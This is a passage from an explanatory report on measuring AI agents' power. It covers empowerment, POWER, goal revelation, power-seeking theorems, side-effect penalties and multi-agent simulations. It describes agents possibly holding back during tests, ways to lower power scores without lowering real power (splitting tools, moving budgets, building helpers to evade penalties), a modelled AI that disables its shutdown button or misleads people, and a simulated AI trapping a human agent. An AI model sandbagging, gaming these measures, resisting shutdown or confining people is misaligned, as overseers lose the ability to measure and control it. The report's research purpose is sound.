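A simulation can also give an upper bound if it covers every possible sequence of actions, but this is practical only for small models. A bound from a proof does not depend on the agent's skill. If an agent has no route to a payment system, replacing its model with a better one won't create a route. But the bound may be far above what the current agent can do, and it is unreliable if the proof leaves out a software flaw or a gullible employee.

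ARC-AGI-3 shows how a test can understate what a model can do. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company retained the reasoning and let the model condense its history, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game.

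Repeating a test only reduces the chance that an agent capable of a task fails every attempt through bad luck. If an agent fails 1,000 independent attempts at a task, an assessor can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 0.3% under the same conditions. But even if the true rate were only 0.1%, at least one copy would almost certainly succeed if a company ran 10,000 copies of the agent. The agent might also have held back during the test, in which case more attempts would not reveal its real success rate.

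Someone choosing an agent for a job should rely on a lower bound, because an option the agent can't use is no help, while someone trying to limit an agent's power should rely on an upper bound, even if it seems pessimistic. The two bounds can leave a comparison undecided. Suppose the office system reaches 8 end states in tests, but its permissions allow 27. The display system's 12 lies between them, so an assessor would have to find out whether the office system's model can use the hiring tool to tell which system has more reachable states.

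## Whether power can be ranked without knowing goals

Neither the display system nor the office system can attain any goal that the other can, so which is more powerful depends on which goals count. An assessor could put the display's 12 messages and the office system's 10 tallies on one list, but the display's lead of 12 to 10 would then depend on how finely the list divided the messages.

A measure that needed no list of goals would avoid this problem. It might also predict behaviour, because if power helps with most goals, an agent with unknown goals should usually prefer the position with the higher score. Work from 2021 to 2026 shows how far such a measure can do each of these things.

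### What attaining goals says about influence

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect empowerment to individual power through a third quantity, *goal revelation*, which is how much an observer could learn about an agent's goal by watching what happens. It is the mutual information between the goal G and the trajectory:

goal revelation = H(G) − H(G | trajectory)

Four equally likely goals give 2 bits of uncertainty. Goal revelation is 2 bits if the trajectory always makes the goal obvious, and zero if the agent's goal makes no difference to what happens. The paper is about a person being helped by a robot, but the definitions work equally well for an AI system acting on its surroundings.

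The main result is a chain of bounds:

floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ influence the agent exercises ≤ empowerment

The floor comes from a simple way of guessing, which is to assume that the agent wanted whatever it got. If the agent attains its goal 90% of the time, and no trajectory satisfies two goals, this guess is right at least 90% of the time. Someone who usually guesses correctly cannot be very uncertain, and a standard result called Fano's inequality converts the success rate into bits. With *N* equally likely goals and an average success rate of *c*, the floor is:

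log₂ *N* − H(*c*) − (1 − *c*) log₂ (*N* − 1)

Here H(*c*) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *c*. With four goals, the floor is 2 bits if success is certain, 1.37 bits at a success rate of 90%, and 0.21 bits at 50%. It is zero at 25%, the rate an agent could achieve by picking a goal at random. Above chance, the floor rises with individual power, so both measures rank positions in the same order.

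The upper bounds hold because a goal can affect the trajectory only through the agent's actions. An observer therefore cannot learn more about the goal than the actions convey, and empowerment is the most that any behaviour could convey. (This version of empowerment covers whole trajectories and lets the agent respond to events along the way.)

The display system has 10.75 bits of empowerment over three moves if different trajectories count as different outcomes. If its goal is to leave one of the 12 messages on the screen, it needs only 3.58 of those bits. An agent therefore needs high empowerment to reliably attain many different goals, but high empowerment doesn't guarantee that it will attain any of them.

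### The useless switchboard

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example in which empowerment ranks the worse of two arrangements higher. A person stands in a hallway with doors to four rooms and a panel of seven on/off switches. The person wants to enter one particular room, which could be any of the four, and has three steps to do it. A robot can either enable the switches and lock the doors, or disable the switches and open the doors.

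When the switches work, the person can flip any one of the seven or do nothing at each step, giving 8 distinguishable choices. Over three steps there are 8³ = 512 possible trajectories, or 9 bits. None of them leads into a room, so the person attains no goal and the trajectory gives no information about which room they wanted.

With the doors open, the person can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step and then stays there. That makes 12 trajectories, and never leaving the hallway is a 13th, which gives log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. The person can attain every goal with certainty, and goal revelation is at its maximum of 2 bits.

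| What the robot allows | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining each goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Doors | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

The switches score 5.30 bits higher on empowerment, and the gap grows without limit as steps are added. With ten steps, they would score 30 bits against 5.36. Counting only end states doesn't change the ranking, because the person can produce 64 patterns of switches in three steps but can end up in only five places.

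A defender of empowerment could reply that the switches are useless only because the example says so, and that the switchboard would be worth having if somebody cared about each pattern of switches. This is a fair point when the assessor knows nothing about the goals, but assessors usually know something. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observe that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust is. Empowerment counts every difference an agent can make, and in any detailed model of the world, most of those differences matter as little to people as the position of a dust particle.

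### A working interface and a scrambled one

Goal revelation does not measure power either. Suppose a drinks machine has one button for tea and one for coffee. It delivers the right drink 90% of the time and otherwise breaks down. Anyone who sees the drink knows which one the customer wanted, so goal revelation is 1 bit 90% of the time, or 0.9 bits on average.

Now suppose someone swaps the wires, and customers keep pressing the button for the drink they want. An observer who knows about the swap can still infer a customer's goal from the drink, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. But the customers' chance of getting what they want falls from 90% to zero, and the lower bound from attainment falls from 0.53 bits to zero. Empowerment does not change, because it does not depend on what anyone wants.

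POWER would not change after the swap either, because it assumes a perfect agent, which would press the other button. That assumption is reasonable for a customer who notices the problem after one cup of tea, but less so for someone using a complicated system whose effects are slow or hard to see. Individual power does fall, provided the assessor has an accurate model of how the person behaves.

For a system already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive another floor that an assessor can estimate from logs, even when goals overlap. It needs the share *p* of sessions in which users get what they were trying to get, and the chance *q* that a session satisfies a goal picked at random from the list:

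goal revelation ≥ *p* log₂ (*p* ÷ *q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂ ((1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *q*))

If the list has eight goals, users succeed in 75% of sessions, and an average session satisfies two of the eight, then *q* is 25% and goal revelation is at least 0.79 bits. The assessor also has to check that users succeed more often than chance, because the formula would still give 0.42 bits if sessions satisfied two goals on average but never the one the user wanted. Someone still has to write the list of goals and label which one each user was pursuing.

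### How often do the measures agree?

The switchboard and the scrambled machine are extreme cases, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each. In every state, an agent had eight actions, each of which led to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Any outcome could be the agent's goal, and the agent took the action most likely to achieve that goal.

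The chain of bounds held in all 50,000 states, as it had to. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. Kendall's correlation between two measures is 1 if they put every pair of states in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. It was 0.75 for empowerment and goal revelation, 0.62 for goal revelation and the floor, and 0.58 for empowerment and the floor. At 0.58, two measures agree on about 79% of pairs.

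Empowerment and goal revelation ranked the same state highest in 58% of environments, and goal revelation and the floor did so in 42%. Two unrelated measures would agree on the best of 50 states only 2% of the time, so this agreement is stronger than the coin flip to which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare it. The best state on one measure also often ranked near the top on another. For example, the state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

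Empowerment is a fairly good substitute for goal attainment in these environments. But the environments suit it unusually well, because every outcome is something the agent might want and no button does the wrong thing. The correlation between empowerment and goal revelation also fell as the environments grew, from 0.86 with four actions and three outcomes to 0.70 with twelve actions and eight outcomes. Real AI systems have far more actions and outcomes, and many of their possible effects are of no interest to anyone.

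### Power as a larger set of lotteries

Even if no single number tracks attainment perfectly, one might still predict what agents choose. Tarsney (2025) examines this possibility in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, using a more general setting than Turner and colleagues' MDPs. An agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. Each plan it could follow gives a *lottery*, meaning a probability for every outcome, and each position in the tree offers a set of lotteries. Tarsney proposes that an agent has more power when this set is larger.

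"Larger" can mean several things, so Tarsney defines four orderings. For each, he asks what an agent with unknown goals would choose. He models the unknown goals by drawing the value of each outcome at random, under three conditions: no outcome is more likely than another to be valuable, no assignment of values is ruled out in advance, and the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. The agent then maximises expected value. The results hold for every way of drawing values that meets these conditions.

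| Ordering | Position A ranks above position B if | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B does, and others too | It is more likely to choose A |
| Interiority | A extends B's set of lotteries in every direction | It is almost certain to choose A |
| Permuted inclusion | A offers a relabelled copy of B's lotteries, and others too | It is at least as likely to choose A |
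| Permuted interiority | A extends a relabelled copy of B's lotteries in every direction | It is more likely to choose A |

Inclusion is probably the most useful of these to an assessor. If an administrator removes one of an agent's tools and changes nothing else, the agent loses some lotteries and gains none, because it could already have chosen not to use the tool. Its power in this sense has not increased, whatever its goals. Tarsney applies similar reasoning to survival. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and with some idealisation it could have had the same one by staying alive and doing nothing. Similarly, free information does not reduce an agent's power in this sense, since an agent that learns something can still act as if it hadn't.

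However, inclusion seldom applies to two different systems, or to choices that involve a trade-off. The display system's outcomes are messages and the office system's are payments, hires and contracts, so neither set includes the other.

Relabelling makes the two systems comparable. Suppose an agent can choose which one to control and cares only about the state after three moves. With a dated ledger, the office system has 27 end states and the display has 12. If each of the 39 is equally likely to be the agent's favourite and there are no ties, the agent chooses the office system 27 times out of 39, or 69% of the time. With tallies only, it does so 10 times out of 22, or 45% of the time. Counting end states predicts choices here because the agent can reach any of them with certainty. But the prediction also assumes that messages are as likely to matter as contracts, which an advertiser and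 an accountant would both dispute.

### Why no complete ranking can predict every choice

All four orderings leave some pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that no ranking can order every pair and also predict what agents are more likely to choose under every distribution of goals that meets the three conditions.

One pair of positions is enough for the proof. Suppose three firms are bidding for a contract, and an agent cares which one wins. With a *veto*, the agent can rule out one firm, and a coin toss decides between the other two. With an *endorsement*, the agent can raise one firm's chance to 3/5, which leaves 1/5 for each of the others.

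An easily pleased agent values two of the firms at 1 and the third at 0. Vetoing the third firm gives it an expected value of 1, while endorsing either of the others gives it only 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5.

A demanding agent values one firm at 1 and the other two at 0. A veto gives its favourite a 1/2 chance of being chosen, while an endorsement gives it a 3/5 chance.

Nearly all agents will choose the veto if nearly all are easily pleased, and the endorsement if nearly all are demanding. Either population is possible when we know nothing about which firm an agent prefers. A complete ranking has to place one option above the other or declare a tie, so it will predict wrongly for at least one of the populations.

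If the best firm is worth 1, the worst 0 and the middle one *x*, the veto gives (1 + *x*) ÷ 2 and the endorsement gives (3 + *x*) ÷ 5. The agent prefers the veto if *x* is more than 1/3. When the three values are independent and uniform, this happens two-thirds of the time.

The measures covered so far also rank this pair differently. The scores below are not Tarsney's, though he suggests the last measure as a natural candidate. The scores ignore delay and treat the winning firm as permanent.

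| Measure | Veto | Endorsement | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.58 bits | 0.21 bits | Veto |
| POWER, with independent uniform rewards | 0.625 | 0.600 | Veto |
| Individual power, if each goal is one firm | −0.42 bits | 0.11 bits | Endorsement |
| Individual power, if each goal is "either of these two firms" | 1.58 bits | 0.94 bits | Veto |
| Average best chance of bringing about each set of outcomes | 0.69 | 0.65 | Veto |

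The ranking by individual power changes with the list of goals because the list reflects how demanding the agent is assumed to be. A goal that only one outcome satisfies implies a more demanding agent than a goal that two of the three satisfy. POWER depends on the same assumption, but less visibly, because the assumption is part of the reward distribution. If every reward function gave 1 to a single firm and 0 to the others, POWER would rank the endorsement higher.

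POWER with a fixed distribution and a count of reachable states both rank every pair of systems. Tarsney's theorem means that any such complete ranking depends on an assumption about goals, and that its predictions are only as reliable as that assumption. An assessor who wants to avoid the assumption has to accept that some pairs of systems cannot be ranked, even as equal.

### Near-absolute power

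This gap in the ranking matters less near the top. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better for any agent, whether its goals are easy or hard to satisfy. Nobody is likely to have absolute power, but expected values change smoothly with probabilities, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

In the bidding example, agents converge quickly on the endorsement as it becomes stronger. If the endorsement raises the chosen firm's chance to 95% and leaves 2.5% for each of the others, an agent prefers it to the veto unless the agent values the middle firm at more than about 95% of the best one. With independent uniform values, the share of agents that choose the endorsement rises from 33% to 95%. The remaining agents would lose at most 0.025 by switching to it.

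Tarsney concludes that predictions about power-seeking are most informative for AI agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, though serious drawbacks or an already comfortable position could still deter an agent from seeking it. Where many parties hold power and none can come close to controlling everything, the theory may predict very little. This is a problem for measurement because the systems assessors can examine today are far from absolute power and similar in power to one another.

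### When the more powerful option is a detour

Turner and colleagues show that even perfect agents may usually choose a position with less POWER, although POWER measures their average success from that position. In their example, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and is optimal for 1/3 of reward functions, while another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal for 2/3 of them.

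The same figures apply to a traveller who can go first to a hill town or to a port. Once in the hill town, the traveller can settle there or take a one-way road to the port. Once in the port, the traveller can settle there or sail to an island and stay. The reward per night at each place is drawn independently from a uniform distribution, and the traveller is very patient.

1. From the hill town, the traveller can settle in any of the three places, so its POWER is the expected highest of three rewards, or 3/4.
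2. From the port, only the port and the island are available, so its POWER is 2/3.
3. The hill town is the traveller's favourite place a third of the time, and only then is it the best first stop.
4. Otherwise the favourite is the port or the island. The traveller can reach both through the hill town, but this delays the journey by a night in a worse place, so going straight to the port is better.

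POWER measures how well the traveller does on average across goals, while the chance that an action is optimal depends on how many goals it is best for, however narrowly. When the hill town is best, it is best by a lot because the traveller gets to live in a better place for good, whereas the port's advantage is only ever the value of a single night. POWER is therefore useful for judging what the traveller could achieve, but it is a poor guide to which way the traveller will go.

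The blog post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* considered it fairly likely that there is a fully general theorem that agents tend to seek states that give them more control over the future. The detour rules out such a theorem if control means POWER. Turner and colleagues do prove that the states agents tend to seek usually have more POWER when two actions lead to separate sets of permanent end states and one set contains a copy of the other. They suggest that such choices are reasonably common when actions are irreversible.

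Reversible actions are harder to score. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 minus the discount rate. At a discount rate of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. For a patient agent, POWER therefore changes substantially only when a step is hard to undo. This seems right as a measure of long-run ability, but an assessor tracking the score would see almost no change when an agent picked up or put down a dangerous tool.

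#### How widely do the theorems apply?

Critics on online forums have argued that readers think the 2021 theorems cover more than they do. One complaint is that the theorems require exact copies, which irregular randomness usually destroys. If one door sticks 10% of the time and its counterpart 11%, the copy is no longer exact. Defenders reply that the theorems should approximately hold in worlds that almost meet this condition. This is plausible, because a small change in the probabilities makes only a small change in POWER, but defenders have only sketched the argument.

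A log of every action distorts POWER much as it distorts empowerment. If every possible log has its own independent reward, a robot vacuum cleaner locked in the hall has as much POWER as a free one, because the log records even its failed attempts to move. Making the reward depend on which rooms are clean restores the difference, but the assessor is then relying on knowledge of what goals are usually about, which a goal-free ranking was supposed to make unnecessary.

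### Can rearranging goals tell us what an agent will do?

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a paper mainly about whether AI poses an existential risk. He imagines replacing an agent's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has 100 such states with independent uniform rewards, a patient agent there has a POWER of 100/101, or about 0.99. An agent that stays active but has only two states to settle in has a POWER of about 0.67. By this measure, an agent has more power counting sheep in Dreamland than doing almost anything else.

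Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would choose Dreamland, designers can easily make them harmless. If agents would see that all the dreams are much the same, then the number of states does not predict what they do, and it is no longer clear why we should expect agents to avoid shutdown just because it is represented as one state.

Assuming that every dream has the same reward answers the second half of the dilemma. Dreamland's POWER is then 1/2, the same as a single shutdown state's and below the active agent's 2/3, so shutdown still reduces power. But this conclusion now depends on a sensible claim about goals, that they rarely distinguish one dream from another and often distinguish one active state from another.

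Thorstad also objects that the theorems count rearrangements of an agent's rewards, although an agent acts on the rewards it has. In one of Thorstad's examples, a man can help an old lady, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to rearrange the four values, and helping her has the highest value in only 6 of them. This does not mean that he was lucky to prefer helping her, or that adding more crimes to the list would make him more dangerous.

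In an earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad calls the underlying problem *designer neutrality*. The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build AI systems, although what matters is how agents will behave given those people's choices. Turner and colleagues agree that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but reply that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, extends the theory from optimal agents to other kinds of decision-maker, including ones that learn from experience. This addresses the objection that real agents are not optimal, but not Thorstad's point about which goals they are likely to have.

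Tarsney's answer is more modest. He treats randomness only as a way to represent ignorance, and does not claim that the goals of actual AI agents are random or anything close to it. An agent might dislike seeking power, but under complete ignorance it is equally likely to enjoy it, so agents might still choose more power on balance. The disagreement is largely about how ignorant we are. Ignorance may be a reasonable starting point for a system nobody has built yet, but an assessor with a finished model can test how it behaves, and should prefer that evidence to a theorem about random goals.

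A higher score can also show that one position is more useful than another, but it is little evidence of how much an agent would sacrifice, or make others sacrifice, to reach it. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too.

An agent can have power by any of these measures without having power over people. Thorstad notes that an agent seeking a better position from which to benefit humanity or save the whales would still count as seeking power. Tarsney makes a similar point with a group of friends ordering a pizza. If each friend would accept whatever toppings any other suggested, each has absolute power over the order. When people want different things and won't defer, one person's power at least partly reduces another's, but a single agent's score doesn't show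 which of these situations the agent is in. An assessor worried about people losing control therefore has to measure the people's power as well as the AI system's.

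## What happens when the score becomes a target

A measure of power may work well until something depends on the score. If a regulator limits the score, a developer can look for ways to lower it without making the system less powerful. An agent trained to keep its score low or high may also learn behaviour that changes the score but not the agent's power. People often call this Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. A score can also mislead when nobody is trying to change it, especially when several agents share a world.

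### Lowering a score without lowering power

The office system, with its three tools and a dated ledger, can reach 27 end states in three moves. Its developer could lower each of the scores below without changing which end states it can reach.

| Change | Score before | Score after | End states, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge the three tools into one that takes the task as an argument | 3 tools | 1 tool | 27 |
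| Give each tool to a separate agent, with a dispatcher that chooses which agent acts | 4.75 bits | 0 bits for each agent | 27 |
| Move the $5,000 budget to a second system that pays whatever the first requests | $5,000 | $0 | 11 |

These are invented examples, not documented cases. The last row has fewer end states because it includes the costs of payments and hires.

After the second change, each of the three agents has one tool and makes exactly three moves, so it can only repeat the same action. Each has one end state and no empowerment, so their scores add up to zero. The dispatcher now makes all the choices, though it has no office tools and only sends messages to the other agents. An assessor who looked only at the dispatcher's tools would miss the 4.75 bits, but would find them by looking at what happens after it sends its messages.

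A developer might make any of these changes for good reasons. Dividing a system into parts can make it safer, and *Formalizing Agents, Power, and Authority* rates "decomposed systems" as low-risk, with medium power and low agency. That rating is reasonable if the parts check each other. For example, if the hiring agent refuses to hire more than one person whatever the dispatcher asks, the number of end states falls from 27 to 20. If the hiring agent obeys every request, the number stays at 27 and the division changes only how the system is reported.

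### Power budgets and composite scores

Gooen's proposed power budget is vulnerable to this problem because it limits each component separately. With a limit of 2 bits, the undivided office system would fail and the three separate agents would pass. Gooen also doesn't say what the limit should be or how to choose it. A system that meets the limit today may not stay under it for long, since the same page models power as growing exponentially. A score of 35 that grows at a continuous rate of 10% a month would exceed a limit of 50 in less than four months.

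The page also proposes a composite score:

score = α × power + β × agency + γ × power × agency

Gooen doesn't set the three weights, and the ranking of systems can depend on them. Gooen estimated AlphaGo's power at 3 and its agency at 0.75, and GPT-4's power at 35 and its agency at 0.35. If α and β are both 1 and γ is 0, AlphaGo scores 3.75 and GPT-4 scores 35.35. Putting agency on the same 100-point scale as power is equivalent to raising β to 100. AlphaGo then scores 78 and GPT-4 scores 70, although AlphaGo can only play Go.

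Gooen suggests comparing systems by dividing this composite score by delegation risk, which is power × agency × misalignment. The result has an odd property:

score ÷ risk = (α ÷ agency + β ÷ power + γ) ÷ misalignment

More power never improves a system's "risk-adjusted capability" ratio, and if β is positive, more power lowers it. If all three weights are 1 and GPT-4's misalignment is 0.1, its ratio is about 38.9. With a tenth of the power, its ratio would rise to 41.4. A developer could therefore maximise the ratio by making a system less capable, which is the opposite of what the framework is meant to encourage.

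### Penalties on side effects

The best-known attempts to train agents against measures like these began around 2018. They aimed to stop an agent from causing needless damage, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room, but they used the same components as measures of power.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward when its actions make states harder to reach. They compare the current state with a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. When chance plays no part, the reachability R of a state is the discount rate raised to the number of steps needed to get there, or 0 if the agent can't get there at all. The penalty is the average loss:

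penalty = average over all states *s* of max(R(baseline, *s*) − R(current, *s*), 0)

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner is in the hall and can lock the kitchen door but never unlock it. There are three states: in the hall with the door unlocked, in the kitchen with the door unlocked, and in the hall with the door locked. With a discount rate of 0.9, their reachabilities from the first state are 1, 0.9 and 0.9. After the robot locks the door, they are 0, 0 and 1. The penalty is (1 + 0.9 + 0) ÷ 3, or 0.63. If the robot goes into the kitchen instead, the penalty is only 0.06, because it can easily come back.

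Averaging over states makes the penalty sensitive to the amount of damage. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, is at its maximum after any irreversible action, so breaking one vase is penalized as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. In one, an agent had to push a box out of its way, either into a corner, where the box would be stuck permanently, or to one side, which required a slightly longer route. The simpler penalty gave the agent no reason to avoid the corner.

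The choice of baseline caused other problems:

- When the baseline was the starting state, an agent in a sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because eating it would be irreversible.
- When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, an agent with a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt could rescue it, collect the reward and put it back to break. This returned the world to the baseline and ended the penalty.

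Krakovna and colleagues solved both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step and predicting the delayed effects of each choice. With this baseline, relative reachability avoided all the bad behaviours they tested for. They don't claim this completely solves the problem of side effects, since there may be bad incentives they haven't considered.

Relative reachability would be a poor limit on power, because it penalises only losses. An agent that obtained a master key and lost nothing would receive no penalty. The formula also gives every state equal weight, so the penalty depends on how finely the model divides the world.

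#### Attainable utility preservation

*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner and co-authors developed, penalises gains as well as losses. It replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals, each represented by a reward function, and compares how well the agent could do at each goal after acting and after doing nothing. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the formula in a version that rescales the penalty:

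adjusted reward = task reward − λ × (total change in attainable value ÷ total attainable value after doing nothing)

The total change adds up how much each goal's attainable value changes, whether it rises or falls. Suppose that if an agent does nothing now, it can still attain a value of 10 for each of two auxiliary goals. An action that earns a task reward of 1 would change these values to 14 and 6. The total change is 8 and the total attainable value is 20, so the penalty is (8/20)λ, or 0.4λ. If doing nothing earns no reward, the agent acts when λ is 2 and refuses when λ is 3. The average attainable value stays at 10, so a measure that averages over goals, such as POWER, would not change.

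The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what the designer wants. Turner reports that randomly generated goals were enough to make agents behave cautiously in small grid worlds. The idea is that if an agent preserves its ability to pursue random goals, it will probably also be able to pursue the correct one if its designers later fix a mistake in its reward. The method also worked in more complex environments based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules, and the agents still did well at their tasks.

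Overman and Bayati point out that the original method requires the best achievable value for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose λ, and gives no guarantee about how often the agent will do something undesirable. Their method, which they tested on language-model agents, replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers and adjusts the strength of the penalty as the agent works.

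#### The helper problem

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, pointed out a different weakness. The penalty covers only what the agent itself could attain, so the agent can avoid the penalty by building a helper that holds the power instead.

Suppose an agent could attain a value of 10 for each of two auxiliary goals. If it builds a powerful helper that obeys all its orders, each value might rise to 50, and the penalty would be 4λ. But if the helper works only on the agent's main task and refuses every other order, the agent's attainable values stay at 10, so it incurs no penalty, however powerful the helper becomes. If the helper's work would change what the agent could attain, the helper could cancel this out, for example by restricting the agent's movements. Even if the agent is penalized for building the helper, this happens only once when the penalty compares each step with doing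 nothing.

Moving a system's budget into another system's name lowers its measured power. An agent could learn to do something similar during training, without anyone intending it, by shifting power to a helper. The natural fix is to count the helper's power as the agent's own, but then the designer has to define a helper. A copy of the agent's program clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether to count a person the agent has persuaded or a company it has hired.

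### Rewarding an agent for human power

Heitzig and Potham observe that both penalties measure the options an agent's actions close off for the agent itself, not what people can do. They propose instead to give an AI system the goal of increasing people's power over the long term. They analyse how such a system would probably behave in simple models, and several results are attractive.

The system would limit the number of options it offers so as not to overwhelm people. In the model, a person who chooses imperfectly has the most individual power with about (e^β − 1) ÷ (ζ − 1) options, where β is how reliably the person chooses and ζ is the exponent in the formula for individual power. If β and ζ are both 2, this is about six options. With six, the person gets the intended result 60% of the time and has 1.09 bits of individual power. With 20, those figures fall to 28% and 0.65 bits. A system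 that maximised empowerment would instead offer as many options as possible.

The system would also ask people to confirm their orders. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and delays matter little, the best policy is to ask once, which raises the person's score for getting what they want from 0.89 to 0.96. The system would usually let people pause it, unless they depended on it too much or were too likely to pause or destroy it. But for most settings of the model, it would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help.

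Heitzig and Potham identify other, less welcome behaviours, although they don't analyse them formally. A system doing research might make discoveries that only it could understand, and so gain more power than the people it was helping. It might also mislead people about what others will do, if accurate beliefs would make them worse at attaining their goals. Heitzig and Potham consider it unclear whether such effects are undesirable, because the system would cause them only when they increased people's power according to the measure, but this argument is weak if the measure is wrong.

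#### Choosing convenient goals

The measure can be wrong if it uses a bad list of goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising individual power can exploit the choice of goals, and say they study a fix in a companion manuscript.

Suppose a list for someone at home contains eight goals about lighting and one about leaving the house. The lights are broken but the front door is open, so the person can attain one goal and has 0 bits of individual power. A robot that repairs the lights and locks the front door raises the score to 3 bits. It has imprisoned the person without tampering with the list or the formula. The useless switchboard inflated the empowerment score in much the same way, so measuring goals instead of states doesn't remove the problem.

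A system that can influence the list of goals can raise the score even more easily by adding goals that people will attain whatever it does. Heitzig and Potham worry that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate lists of goals and models of the world, and so lead to wishful thinking.

As a partial safeguard, Heitzig and Potham recommend that the system maximise the score only softly, choosing higher-scoring actions more often but not always. If one action scores 1 bit higher than another, a softness setting of 1 makes the system choose it twice as often, and a setting of 5 makes it 32 times as often. They expect their measures to miss some important aspects of power, and soft maximisation limits how strongly the system exploits those gaps. But the system will also sometimes choose an action that the measures correctly score as worse.

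### When one agent confines another

A score can mislead even if nobody tries to influence it, because one agent's options can depend on another's. A guard who stands in a doorway gives up the freedom to walk around but gains control over the person inside.

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, explored this situation in 2022, in the last of three posts on power-seeking among several agents. Two agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI, moved around a maze with 31 cells. The human agent first learned the best policy for each of many random goals while alone in the maze. Those policies then stayed fixed while the AI agent, which had its own random goals, learned the best response to each. Harris calculated each agent's POWER for every combination of positions.

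The human agent and the AI agent had statistically independent goals, but their POWER scores were negatively correlated. The human agent scored highest when it stood at a junction and the AI agent was in a dead end. This happened even when the two could pass through each other.

When the human and AI agents could no longer occupy the same cell, short-sighted agents got in each other's way, so both scored lower when they were next to each other and their interests conflicted less than before. Far-sighted agents' interests conflicted more. The AI agent's POWER was highest when the human agent was in a dead-end corridor and the AI agent was two steps away from being able to block the exit.

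The AI agent's score was therefore higher when it was in a position to trap the human agent than after it had done so. To keep the human agent confined, the AI agent would have to stay at the mouth of the corridor and give up most of its own options. A measure of those options would fall just when an observer would say the AI agent had taken control.

Harris describes the conclusions as based on anecdotal examples instead of a systematic study. The set-up also favours the AI agent, because the human agent never adapts to it. Each combination of the two agents' positions had its own random reward, so the AI agent's reward depended directly on where the human agent stood. This probably helps to explain why trapping the human agent was valuable, since an AI agent that cared only about its own position would have had less reason to do so.

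Giving up options can also help in bargaining. Suppose an AI purchasing agent would pay up to $1,000 for some equipment, and the supplier would accept $600. If the agent's company makes it impossible for the agent to pay more than $600, and the supplier knows this, the supplier may well agree to that price. The agent has fewer possible actions but gets a better deal.

### Measuring relative power

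An agent can lower its own score and still gain an advantage over others, so detecting such cases requires a measure that compares agents. Suppose a guard and a visitor can each reach 10 rooms. The guard then blocks a corridor, which leaves the guard with 5 rooms and the visitor with 2. The guard's own score has fallen by 1 bit, but the guard now has 2.5 times as many options as the visitor, a lead of 1.32 bits.

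An assessor should report each party's power as well as the lead, because the lead would be the same if the guard had 25 rooms and the visitor kept all 10, which would be much better for the visitor. It would also be useful to know how much of the visitor's power depends on the guard's choices. In this example, the visitor can reach 10 rooms if the guard stays away and 2 if the guard blocks the corridor, so even before blocking anything, the guard controls log₂ 10 − log₂ 2, or 2.32 bits, of the visitor's power.

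Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, extend empowerment to agents that interfere with each other. Each agent tries to control its own future state, and other agents' actions count as noise. When an agent controls a single quantity, such as the angle of a pendulum, their formula reduces to:

empowerment = ½ log₂ (1 + signal ÷ (noise + interference))

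The signal is the strength of the agent's effect on that quantity. With a signal of 15 and noise of 1, an agent has 2 bits of empowerment. If another agent adds interference of 4, the first agent's empowerment falls to 1 bit, even though its signal is still 15.

Shah and colleagues simulated two pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. A separate agent turned each pendulum and tried to maximise its own empowerment. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to hold its pendulum upright and use the tendon to constrain the weaker one. When the agents had similar strength, both pendulums could stand upright together, but each agent generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent would. The stronger agent's domination was a side effect of seeking control over its own future, since neither agent had a goal of dominating the other.

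The result changed when the stronger agent tried to maximise the weaker one's empowerment instead. The weaker agent could then get its pendulum upright in many cases where it couldn't have done so alone. Who ends up with power therefore depends on whose power the stronger agent is trying to increase, as well as on how strong each agent is.

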